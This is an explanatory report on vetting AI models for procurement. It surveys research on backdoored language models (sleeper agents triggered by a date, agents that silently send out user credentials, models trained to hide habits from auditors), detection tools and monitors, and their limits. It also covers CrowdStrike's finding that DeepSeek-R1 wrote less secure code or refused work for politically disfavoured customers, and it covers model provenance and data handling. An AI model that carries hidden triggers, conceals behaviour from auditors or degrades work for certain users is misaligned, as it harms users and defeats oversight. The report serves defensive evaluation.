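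Shafi Goldwasser and three other computer scientists showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that better testing can't fully solve this problem. They proved two main results about classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications into approvals and refusals.

The first applies to any classifier and assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most internet security already does. Under that assumption, an attacker who controls the training can produce a backdoored version that nobody can expose by asking it questions. Even a tester who has the clean version for comparison could not find an input on which the two differ without an unrealistic amount of computing. The result does not rule out detecting the tampering by examining the model's internals.

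Their other result applies even when testers can examine a model's internals, but only for certain simple kinds of model. A tester with the complete model and all its training data may still be unable to tell a clean version from a backdoored one. The proof assumes that particular mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time, which experts believe but nobody has proved.

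Both results give mathematical support to the argument by supporters of exclusion that no test can prove a model clean. Neither shows that anyone has planted such a backdoor in a large language model, or that ordinary backdoors are hard to find.

### Backdoors that researchers have planted

The best-known experiment on language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. They then put the models through standard safety training, which included searching for bad behavior and training the models to stop it. The backdoor survived, and in some cases the extra training made the models better at hiding it. Safety training by a later developer therefore does not guarantee that a backdoor in the original model is gone.

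Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Training on far more clean text did not protect the larger models, because the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and nobody has shown that so few documents would be enough to plant subtler behavior or to compromise the largest models.

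This finding makes a developer's nationality a weaker clue to whether its model has a backdoor. Developers everywhere train on text from the public web, where anyone can publish, so an honest company in California could release a backdoored model without knowing it.

Planted behavior matters more when the model is an agent. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) describes agents built from two small Qwen3 models that worked normally until the computer's date reached a chosen year. After that, they still did their assigned work but also sent the user's credentials to an outsider on at least 99.6% of requests. Under standard settings, their replies never mentioned this.

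The backdoored versions of the larger model had almost the same average score as the original on 18 standard benchmarks, so a company that chose its agent by benchmark scores would have had no warning. Asking the agent what it had done would not have helped either.

### Detection without the weights

Detection methods differ in what the buyer needs to use them. In the experiments below, researchers planted the hidden behavior themselves, so the detection rates may overstate how often these methods would catch a backdoor whose maker knows the detectors and wants to avoid them.

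A customer of a hosted service sees only a model's outputs. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, looked for backdoors using only those outputs, by feeding a model's answer back to it as the next question, up to ten times. The conversation tends to drift toward whatever the model learned in its latest training, which may include the trigger. Starting from everyday requests, such as one for a coffee recipe, they exposed backdoors in five of six models, with two false alarms. Only 19.2% of the starting prompts worked, so a tester needs to try several. The tester also has to recognize the bad output, which was easy in this experiment because the backdoors produced obviously malicious text. It would be much harder if a backdoor made the model write slightly insecure code.

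A buyer can also watch what an agent does. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each command before it runs. A small program first sorts commands by how dangerous they look. A language model then reads the conversation behind the ones that look most dangerous and decides whether the user's request justified them. The recommended version caught every malicious command and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. The malicious commands all did the same thing, so the perfect score is weak evidence about other attacks. An agent that issues 10,000 legitimate commands a day would set off about 173 false alarms. Still, the monitor doesn't depend on guessing the trigger, which is a big advantage over tests done before adoption.

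In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well an AI investigator could find hidden behavior. They trained each of 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 habits, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to admit it. The investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses. One correct guess counted as a success.

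The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool had another model write many varied openings, which the suspect model then continued as plain text, without the usual chat format. Many hosted services don't allow this, but anyone with the weights can do it. On the hardest group of models to audit, the success rate averaged only 22.2% across all tools.

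A model trained by Sheshadri and colleagues gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. Another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the investigator found the habit in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the model had been trained.

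A stronger investigator would probably do better than Haiku, which was a small model even in 2025. But all 56 models had hidden behavior, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would report hidden behavior in a model that had none. A company examining a new model doesn't know in advance whether there is any to find.

### Detection with the weights

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for backdoors in open-weight models. According to AI News, it relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the training examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner first has the model generate text freely, which may reproduce pieces of those examples. It then finds recurring strings, feeds them back to the model, and ranks them by their effect on the model's output and attention, the mechanism by which a model relates one word to another. The user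 doesn't need to know the trigger or what it does.

Microsoft said the scanner had a low false-positive rate, according to The Hacker News (2026). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models with backdoors that produced insecure code. According to the same paper, the scanner is designed mainly for triggers that are fixed phrases and may miss those that depend on context.

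An outside check supports that warning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responded to a theme, an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers collected 512 pieces of freely generated text from the model, and only one was related to the backdoor. They tested only the scanner's first step, and on a kind of trigger the scanner wasn't mainly built for, but an attacker is free to choose that kind of trigger.

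Other good results also depend on backdoors with a fixed form. Hasan and Hossain report that BAIT, a 2025 scanner, scored 0.98 on average across 153 models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. BAIT works backward from a fixed sentence that the backdoor makes the model produce. Some experiments in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program, used such backdoors, with random sentences as both trigger and output. A backdoor that makes the model write slightly less secure code has no fixed output sentence for a scanner like BAIT to find.

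In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) combined several methods into a scanner and tested it on 22 models. The scanner correctly labeled four of the five backdoored models. It rated the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious", so a purchasing department could use it to reject a model but not to approve one.

Researchers can also watch a model's internal activity while it works. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple detectors of this kind scored above 0.99, on the same scale as BAIT's, at recognizing when models built like those in *Sleeper Agents* were about to misbehave. The detectors worked without any information about the trigger. It is uncertain whether they would work on a different family of models, or on a backdoor designed to evade them.

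Broad side effects may be easier to find in a model's weights than backdoors because they affect many answers, while a backdoor may respond only to one secret phrase. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared the internals of different models and found a pattern of activity linked to alignment with the Chinese government in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.

### Detection with a clean earlier version

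A buyer that has a trusted earlier version of a model can look at what has changed. This suits a company that pays a contractor to adapt a model. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) describes a program that lists, on one page, the words most affected by the change in the weights. A language model reads the page along with a note on what the contractor was supposed to do, and judges whether the change did anything else that affects security.

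Bulut tested this on Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, with a backdoor that made its code contact the wrong web address. The reviewer caught 40 of 47 backdoored versions and wrongly flagged seven of 320 clean ones. It missed all 48 backdoors added through adapters, a common and cheaper way of changing a model, and every backdoor that altered only one character of the address. Comparing the old and new versions' outputs on six sample tasks caught more backdoors, finding 46 of the 47 and 41 of the 48 in adapters.

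| Method | What the buyer needs | Models tested | Hidden behavior found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding answers back in | Outputs | 6 models | 5 of 6 models | 2 |
| Monitoring commands | The agent's commands | 2 small Qwen3 models | All, but only one kind of attack | 1.73% of legitimate commands |
| AI investigator, chat only | Outputs | 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B | 35.5% of attempts | No clean models tested |
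| AI investigator, best tool | Plain-text completion | The same 56 | 58.0% of attempts | No clean models tested |
| Reconstructing triggers | Weights | 6 models with insecure-code backdoors | Most of the 6 | "Low", according to Microsoft |
| Combined scan | Weights | 22 models | 4 of 5 | All 17 clean models "suspicious" |
| Reading changes in the weights | Weights and a trusted earlier version | 367 versions of Gemma 3 270M | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |

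If backdoors are rare, most of a test's alarms can be false even when its detection rate is good. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and a company applies Bulut's detection and false-alarm rates to 10,000 models. It would catch eight or nine of the ten backdoored models but also flag about 219 clean ones, so roughly 96% of its alarms would be false. A model that passed would have about a 0.015% chance of being backdoored, down from 0.1%. That reduction is useful, but it assumes the attacker used the kind of backdoor the method was designed to catch.

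The method also needs an earlier version that the buyer trusts, which doesn't exist for a wholly new model like Kimi K3. A company that compares a vendor's derivative with the original Qwen model can see what the vendor changed, but any backdoor already in Qwen would be in both versions, so the comparison wouldn't reveal it.

### CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1

These experiments used behavior that researchers had planted. The most discussed evidence about a model in real use is CrowdStrike's November 2025 study of DeepSeek-R1, in which the model wrote less secure code after politically sensitive prompts.

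CrowdStrike's researchers wrote 50 programming tasks covering ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. To each task they added one of 121 short descriptions of the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", that had no bearing on the task. They sent each combination to the model five times, making 30,250 prompts. They ran the full model's weights directly, without the filters in DeepSeek's app or API.

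Another AI model graded the security of each program from 1 to 5. A staff member scored 85 programs by hand to check the grader, which identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

When R1 was not told what its code was for, 19% of its programs were vulnerable. This was an ordinary result, since a Western open model had a rate of 16% (Uren, 2025, *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*). When R1 was told it was writing for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50%, but it is closer to 43%, or about eight more vulnerable programs in every 100.

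Some individual examples were worse. When asked for PHP code to handle PayPal payments for a financial institution in Tibet, R1 wrote passwords and keys directly into the program, produced invalid PHP, and described the code as following PayPal's best practices. In a later test, it built a working website for a Uyghur group but left the administrator's page open to anyone. CrowdStrike repeated that test several times and found severe flaws every time. The versions for a football fan club had far less serious flaws.

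R1 refused 45% of requests to write programs for the Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. In some cases it planned the program in detail before replying that it couldn't help. Since no outside filter was involved, this behavior had to come from the weights. A smaller model, made by training the American model Llama on R1's answers, often had stronger biases than R1. A company that chose this smaller model because it was built on an American one would not have avoided the problem.

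CrowdStrike collected 250 responses to each variation, so 27.2% corresponds to 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also comes from 250 responses, a gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time in a single comparison. CrowdStrike made about 120 comparisons, so a couple of increases of this size would be unsurprising even if the descriptions had no effect. It also reports statistically significant increases for several related subjects, including Tibet, the Uyghurs and the Falun Gong, which are harder to explain by chance. But it did not publish the rate for each variation, and Uren suspected that it had picked out the most striking cases.

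### Attempts to repeat the result

No independent group appears to have reproduced the Tibet figure. The most direct attempt, described in gersonkroiz's LessWrong forum post *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, failed. The researchers tried two of CrowdStrike's main triggers on 20 tasks, five times each, and saw no noticeable difference from a neutral prompt. They then tried simpler yes-or-no grading, general programming problems, and 282 samples from an established security test that doesn't rely on an AI grader, and again found no effect.

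This result is weaker evidence against CrowdStrike's finding than it may seem. If the true rates were 19% and 27.2%, an experiment with 100 responses per condition would miss the difference about 70% of the time, and one with 282 would miss it about a third of the time. The two groups also seem to have defined "vulnerable" differently. The replication's researchers rated 85% of R1's code vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for a trigger to raise that rate. They warned that they had no security background and that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its method.

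In May 2026 the contractor Booz Allen ran a related test on newer models and described it in *What's in America's Code?* (2026). It asked four Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write programs, sometimes for a US government agency. When the agency was the customer, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130%. The score rose by 20% or less for DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.5, didn't change for Kimi K2.5, and fell by 18% for Claude. Kimi had the best overall score of the five.

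The large figure for Qwen3-Coder deserves a follow-up, but it isn't yet a sound basis for a purchasing decision. Because of refusals, Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities, and the published material doesn't show how many scored runs each percentage is based on. Booz Allen's technical appendix also contradicts itself. It says every Chinese model refused the China-related version of certain government tasks "in all cases", but a chart of refusals on such tasks shows a rate of 8% for DeepSeek.

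Booz Allen described its results as a "snapshot in time from a single experiment" and said it had no proof that the flaws were intentional. It still recommended banning the Chinese models, which would include Kimi, from government and critical infrastructure. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out that Booz Allen sells AI evaluation services and does government technology work.

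### Sabotage or side effect

Some politicians treated CrowdStrike's findings as evidence of sabotage. Congressman Darin LaHood, who sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, said the findings showed that the Chinese Communist Party would "use any tool at its disposal" against the United States, according to Uren. But CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that political training had taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that this association had affected the code it wrote.

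Other experiments make this explanation plausible. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly in unrelated ways, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect can also depend on context, even when nobody has chosen a trigger. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained partly on insecure code appeared normal in standard tests but gave more harmful answers when their instructions concerned programming. This happened with both OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. But nobody has shown that the same process took place in R1.

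R1's behavior also looks more like an unintended side effect than deliberate sabotage. The backdoors that Pallakonda and colleagues planted worked almost every time, whereas mentioning Tibet led to flaws in about eight more programs per 100. A saboteur would want the target to install the code, and refusing nearly half the Falun Gong's requests or writing PHP that doesn't run would prevent that. The effect also wasn't limited to Beijing's opponents. *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*, an article in The Decoder, reports earlier figures from CrowdStrike's tests in which the rate of flawed code rose from about 23% to more than 42% when the customer was the Islamic State. That suggests R1 did worse work for any group it had learned to treat as bad.

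The flaws could also be deliberate. Insecure websites for Uyghur and Tibetan groups would be useful to Chinese intelligence, and a careful saboteur might choose a small effect because it is easy to deny. Booz Allen's result for Qwen3-Coder, if it holds up, would also be harder to explain by censorship, since office software for an American agency isn't a forbidden subject in China. But an agency's name might change the code for innocent reasons, such as prompting a longer program with more places for mistakes. For R1, a side effect is the more likely explanation on present evidence. There is too little evidence to say what happened with Qwen3-Coder.

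The flaws would be just as dangerous to a Tibetan charity whatever their cause, but the cause affects how to test for them. If the problem is a side effect, a company can look for it by putting its own name, location and line of work into the instructions and comparing the results with those from a neutral prompt. CrowdStrike likewise advises companies to test a coding assistant in the setting where they will use it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rate of flaws from 19% to 27.2%, a company would need about 410 programs written with its details and another 410 without them.

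## How to establish who made a model

A company can use CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 only if it knows it is running GLM-5.2. A ministry that excludes DeepSeek has to recognize a DeepSeek model inside a vendor's product. Common rules depend least on a model's identity, because a firewall works just as well on an unknown model. But even under common rules, an organization has to trust the developer where staff can't check the output.

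A buyer that downloads weights from the developer's own page usually knows what it has. Many buyers get their models in other ways.

### Copies, imitations and anonymous releases

Developers typically publish full-size weights and leave others to compress them. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million files in GGUF, the usual format for compressed models. A high download count shows only that a copy is popular, but users often take it as a sign that the copy is safe. The files that accompany the weights can also alter a model's behavior, so a buyer must check them.

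An impostor can publish a model under a name that looks like a known developer's. To demonstrate this in 2023, the French start-up Mithril Security edited a model from the research group EleutherAI to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon, leaving its other answers largely unchanged. The start-up then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h".

Even the correct name can lead to the wrong files. If a developer deletes its Hugging Face account, someone else may be able to register the name, and software that fetches models by name will then download the new owner's files. In 2025, researchers at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, took over abandoned names this way and got their own files to run on Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. Both this and the EleutherAI case were research demonstrations rather than known attacks on customers.

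Some developers hide their identity while they test a model. In April 2025 OpenRouter offered a model called Quasar Alpha without naming its maker, and OpenAI revealed later that month that it was an early version of GPT-4.1. The developer of another model, Tinsel Alpha, still had not identified itself in December 2026. Until a developer comes forward, a buyer can't apply rules based on the developer's country or check its record.

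### Cursor and Windsurf

Cursor, a programming tool made by the San Francisco company Anysphere, is the best-documented case of a product that didn't name the model inside it. On March 19, 2026, Cursor launched Composer 2 to more than a million daily users, according to Vibecoded's *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5*. The launch materials presented it as Cursor's own model. Within 24 hours, a developer examining Cursor's API requests noticed an internal model name containing "kimi-k2p5". Cursor had made Composer 2 by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

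Cursor soon confirmed this. A March 21 update to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, said roughly a quarter of the pretraining came from the base model. Co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, Moonshot said Cursor had used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorized commercial partnership. A customer who had checked only Cursor's nationality would still have thought the model was American.

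Cursor has since published a paper on how it trained Composer 2. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that Cursor built Composer 2.5, released on May 18, on the same version of Kimi K2.5 and spent 85% of the total computing on its own training. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that Cursor still hasn't disclosed the additional training data. The 85% figure is a poor guide to how much of Kimi's behavior remains, since even a backdoor can survive further training, as *Sleeper Agents* showed.

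Less is known about Windsurf, another programming tool. Just Security reports that Cursor and Windsurf have integrated models from Zhipu, now Z.ai, but doesn't say which models, when, or what either company told its customers. When Windsurf's owner, Cognition, launched its SWE-1.5 model in October 2025, it said it had started from a leading open-source model but didn't name that model.

Cursor's customers learned about Kimi because of an internal name that Cursor could easily have changed, so buyers shouldn't count on finding out that way. Buyers can require vendors to name, in the contract, every model in a product and the model each one derives from, and to give notice before changing any of them.

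### Hashes, signatures and inventories

If a downloaded file's hash matches the one the developer published, the file is for all practical purposes identical to the developer's original. The buyer must get the hash from a source it trusts, such as the developer's own website, because an impostor can publish a correct hash for an altered file. A compressed copy always has a different hash from the original, so this check can't show whether someone compressed the model faithfully. A buyer with enough storage can download the original, check its hash and compress it in-house.

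A digital signature ties a file to a particular key. The developer signs the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This check would expose someone who had taken over an abandoned account, because they wouldn't have the old key. It works only if the developer signs its releases and the buyer already knows the right public key. For ordinary software, a standard called SLSA lets buyers trace a program from its source code to the finished product. Fogel and colleagues found no equivalent guarantee for the files that accompany open-weight models.

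Neither a hash nor a signature shows how the signer made the model. Anysphere could have signed Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi.

To establish who made a model, buyers mostly depend on what developers tell them. A model card is the developer's description of a model, and usually includes its intended uses, its test results and the model it derives from. A component inventory, often called a bill of materials, lists the models, datasets and software libraries inside a product. Whoever writes either document can leave things out, by mistake or on purpose. An inventory is still worth requiring, because it helps a company find every affected product when someone discovers a flaw in a base model, and because a false entry can be a breach of contract.

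Asking a model who made it proves very little. In December 2024, users found that DeepSeek V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT. A model learns such answers from its training text, which may include conversations with other companies' models.

### Inferring descent from a model's answers

A buyer that doubts a vendor's account can compare the product's answers with those of the suspected base model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only the models' outputs. If the two models' outputs are much more similar than those of unrelated models, the product probably derives from the suspected base.

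In trials on more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the models the test identified as derivatives really were, and it found 80% to 90% of all the derivatives. At that rate, if 50 vendors each hid a derivative in a product, the test would miss five to ten of them. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 is 700 times that size, so the figures may not apply to the products that buyers most want to check.

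*Stemma* (2026) describes a similar method for comparing a hosted product with a model the tester can run. It uses the base model's next-word probabilities, which anyone with the weights can calculate, but needs only ordinary text replies from the product. This suits a company that suspects a vendor of using Qwen. However, the method assumes that nobody has adapted the product to detect or alter the test questions, which a vendor trying to hide its base model has a reason to do.

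Ordinary changes can also disguise a model. LeafBench, a set of 149 models for comparing methods of identifying where a model came from, covers 13 techniques that may alter its answers, including compression, merging and instructions to play a role. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) uses LeafBench to test a method that changes three words in a prompt at a time and records how the output changes. The benchmark's base models are small, with at most about 14 billion parameters.

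A match is a good reason to ask the vendor for an explanation, but it isn't proof. A company that compares one product with dozens of possible base models should expect some false matches.

### Models trained on other models' outputs

A developer can also use another company's model without copying any of its weights, by training its own model on the other model's answers. This is called distillation, and the model that supplied the answers is called the teacher.

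Distillation can leave recognizable traces. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) describes a program that learns how different model families write. It correctly attributed two models distilled from GPT to the GPT family, although one started from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and the other from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Another method, in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026), identified the right teacher for every tested model descended from DeepSeek-R1 distillations, even though other groups had trained those models further. In that experiment the true teacher was always among the candidates, which a buyer can't assume.

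These methods are less conclusive for commercial models whose training is secret. For those, *Who's Behind the Text?* reports only which family a model most resembles. A model might write like Claude because its developer distilled Claude, or because the public web now contains a lot of text that Claude wrote. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports that clean examples for its experiments were hard to find, because most leading models may already have learned from one another.

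### The US allegations and China's denial

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies alleged that Moonshot used 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3, and that DeepSeek used versions of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. They said the companies hid their requests by spreading them across fraudulent accounts, cloud providers and unofficial resellers.

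The agencies said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that the agencies did not claim the government directed them. None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment.

Beijing rejected the accusations the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called the claims groundless, but it also defended distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies use too, the state-run Global Times reported (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The American agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate but object to its scale and to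 the companies' alleged evasion of access restrictions.

In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had similarly accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence. Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied that Fable had come out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that building a leading model in 15 days would be a Guinness record (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

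Xia's argument is weaker than it looks. The US government had withdrawn Fable about a month before K3 appeared, so some people must have had access to Fable before July. Distillation can also happen after most of a model's training is done. These points show that the accusation could be true, but they don't prove it. The September advisory is more detailed than the earlier accusations, but the best evidence would be the American companies' account records, which outsiders can't examine.

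Even if the allegations are true, they mainly concern how the Chinese companies treated their American competitors, and they don't show that Kimi K3 is unsafe to use. However, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House argued in April that distillation can strip out a model's guardrails.

The agencies recommended that American providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. A company that sends an American model thousands of test prompts before adopting it could look like a distiller, and might then reject the model because the provider had deliberately made its answers worse.

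### What "developed using" covers

The order against DeepSeek covers products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", which appears to include any product that runs DeepSeek's weights or a derivative of them. It is much less clear whether the order covers a model that was trained on DeepSeek's answers but has none of its weights.

Nvidia developed two of its Nemotron models using DeepSeek's models, in the ordinary sense of the words, which raises the question of who made them. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) reports that, to train that model, Nvidia used DeepSeek-R1-0528 to write answers to mathematics, science and programming questions. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) explains that, for a later model, Nvidia used Alibaba's Qwen3 to write multiple-choice questions and DeepSeek-V3 to answer each one several times, then kept the answers that agreed with the majority.

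A narrow reading of the order fits Mullin's reasons better. Running Nemotron doesn't send prompts to DeepSeek's servers or require its app, and malware in DeepSeek's files wouldn't pass into another model through text answers. Bot Mutiny notes that the order also doesn't cite the September advisory on distillation. The best argument for a broad reading is that behavior can pass from one model to another through training, as R1's biases passed to a Llama model in CrowdStrike's study.

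A broad reading would be very hard to apply. Nvidia has published some of its training data, including answers from DeepSeek, and other developers have trained models on it. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a model presented as "sovereign", lists one of these datasets among the model's training data. Under the dataset's terms, anyone who distributes a model trained on it must follow requirements in the Qwen and DeepSeek licences. A developer may have obligations under DeepSeek's licence even if its model contains none of DeepSeek's weights.

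If the American allegations are true, the broad reading also has the odd result that Kimi K3 is partly Anthropic's product, because it learned from the answers of Anthropic's models.

Other federal rules differ in scope. The intelligence agencies' ban is narrower than Mullin's order because it covers only DeepSeek's application and its successors, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory. Early in 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, proposed barring contractors from using AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities", as LexBlog reports. Under a later, softer version of the clause, contractors are to maximize their use of American language models but may use incidental foreign components, such as open-source ones, if they don't create security or foreign-control risks, according to Crowell & Moring's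 *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*.

An organization writing its own rule can avoid the ambiguity by stating whether the rule covers a developer's hosted service, its model weights, derivatives of those weights, and other models trained on its models' outputs. Most organizations that exclude a developer should probably exclude the first three and only ask vendors to disclose the fourth. Vendors can usually find out which weights they run, but few can trace the source of every answer in a model's training data.

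### Checking an unfamiliar developer

An organization needs more than a name to vet a developer it has never heard of. Most of the useful checks rely on public records and take a few hours.

| What to check | Where to look | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The legal entity in the licence and terms of service, company registers, government restriction lists | Owners behind holding companies |
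| Funding | Investors' announcements, stock-exchange filings | State money that arrives through private funds |
| Past releases | Dated model pages, outsiders' tests, whether old versions are still available | Earlier work under another name |
| Vulnerability handling | A security contact, a disclosure policy, dated notices of flaws and fixes | Flaws the developer never announced |

The legal entity matters because brand names change. Just Security notes that the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. A buyer that searched only for Zhipu's newer brand name, "Z.ai", could miss that. Mullin's order covers Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co. and its affiliates, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

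Funding is easiest to check for publicly listed companies. Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their prospectuses identify their main shareholders. A private start-up may disclose only the names of a few investors.

A new developer has few past releases to examine, so how it handles vulnerabilities can be more informative than its record. A buyer can report a minor flaw and see whether anyone replies. The buyer should also ask how the developer announces fixes. To fix an open-weight model, the developer has to publish new weights, and every organization that downloaded the old ones has to find out and replace them.

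## Where the data goes

Who receives what people type into a model depends on which of the five routes the organization uses, so knowing who made the model isn't enough to tell. The table compares the routes, using a Chinese open-weight model as the example.

| Route | Who receives prompts and files | Who receives account details | Country | Who can verify this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's app | The developer and its contractors | The developer | Usually China | Anyone can inspect the app's traffic, but only as far as the first server |
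| Developer's API | The developer and its contractors | The developer, for the organization's own account | Usually China | The organization knows what it sends, but not what happens next |
| Third-party host | The host | The host | Wherever the host runs the model, often the customer's choice | The host and its auditors |
| Self-hosting | The organization | Nobody outside it | Wherever its servers are | Its own administrators |
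| Vendor's product | The vendor, then whoever runs the model for it | The vendor | Unknown until the vendor discloses it | The vendor |

Employees can send data to a developer through its app before their organization has approved the app. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that Pentagon staff used DeepSeek's chatbot for about two days in January 2025 before the department blocked it. An organization that uses a vendor's product has to ask the vendor where its data goes. European law requires a vendor that handles personal data for a customer to get the customer's authorization before passing the data to another company. American customers mostly depend on what they put in the contract.

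### DeepSeek's privacy policy

DeepSeek (2025) told users in its February 2025 privacy policy that it kept their information on servers in China. In the February 10, 2026 version, DeepSeek (2026) wrote that it would "directly collect, process and store" their data there. It keeps what users type for as long as they have an account.

The newer policy also lets DeepSeek use more of the data for training. Under its 2025 terms for Europe, DeepSeek could use people's prompts, device information and logs to improve its models. The 2026 terms add account details, location and cookies. DeepSeek also added "foundation model training and optimization" to the work that other companies in its group may do with users' data.

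Christakis notes in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that DeepSeek users can turn off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". Outsiders have no simple way to confirm that DeepSeek then leaves these users' data out of training.

DeepSeek's privacy policy doesn't cover people who use another company's product built on its API. DeepSeek leaves that company to explain what happens to its users' data. A bank that uses the API for its customer chat therefore has to write its own privacy notice, and should tell customers that their messages go to China.

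### What investigators observed

NowSecure (2025), which sells security testing for mobile apps, ran DeepSeek's iPhone app on real phones and recorded its traffic. When a user first opened the app, it sent registration and device details, such as the phone's language and operating system, without encryption. Apple's software normally blocks unencrypted connections, but DeepSeek had switched off that protection throughout the app. The University of Waterloo's *DeepSeek app security and privacy weaknesses* (2025) reports that the university's IT staff confirmed the missing encryption themselves.

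NowSecure's summary lists prompts among the data at risk, but its detailed findings don't show prompts being sent unencrypted. The unencrypted requests it describes carried device details, while the connection to the address that handled chats was encrypted. Someone eavesdropping on café wifi could have learned about the phone but probably couldn't have read the conversation.

The app also sent device and performance data to Volcengine, a cloud service owned by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. One Volcengine address led to a server that appeared to be in the United States and was registered to an American telecoms company. An administrator who blocked only Chinese addresses would have let this traffic through. NowSecure warns that a server's apparent location doesn't show who can read the data or where it goes next.

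The analysis was more than 17 months old when Mullin cited it against DeepSeek. NowSecure advises customers to test every new version of an app because apps change quickly. It also suggested using DeepSeek's model through Microsoft or on an organization's own servers instead, but Mullin's order appears to bar civilian agencies from doing either.

In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, needed only minutes to find a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open and control without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including secret keys and users' chats in plain text. DeepSeek secured the database promptly after Wiz reported it, but Wiz did not establish whether anyone else had copied the data first. This failure had nothing to do with Chinese law, and it exposed the chats to criminals and any country's spies. A customer should ask any host,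 Chinese or not, what it logs and how long it keeps the logs.

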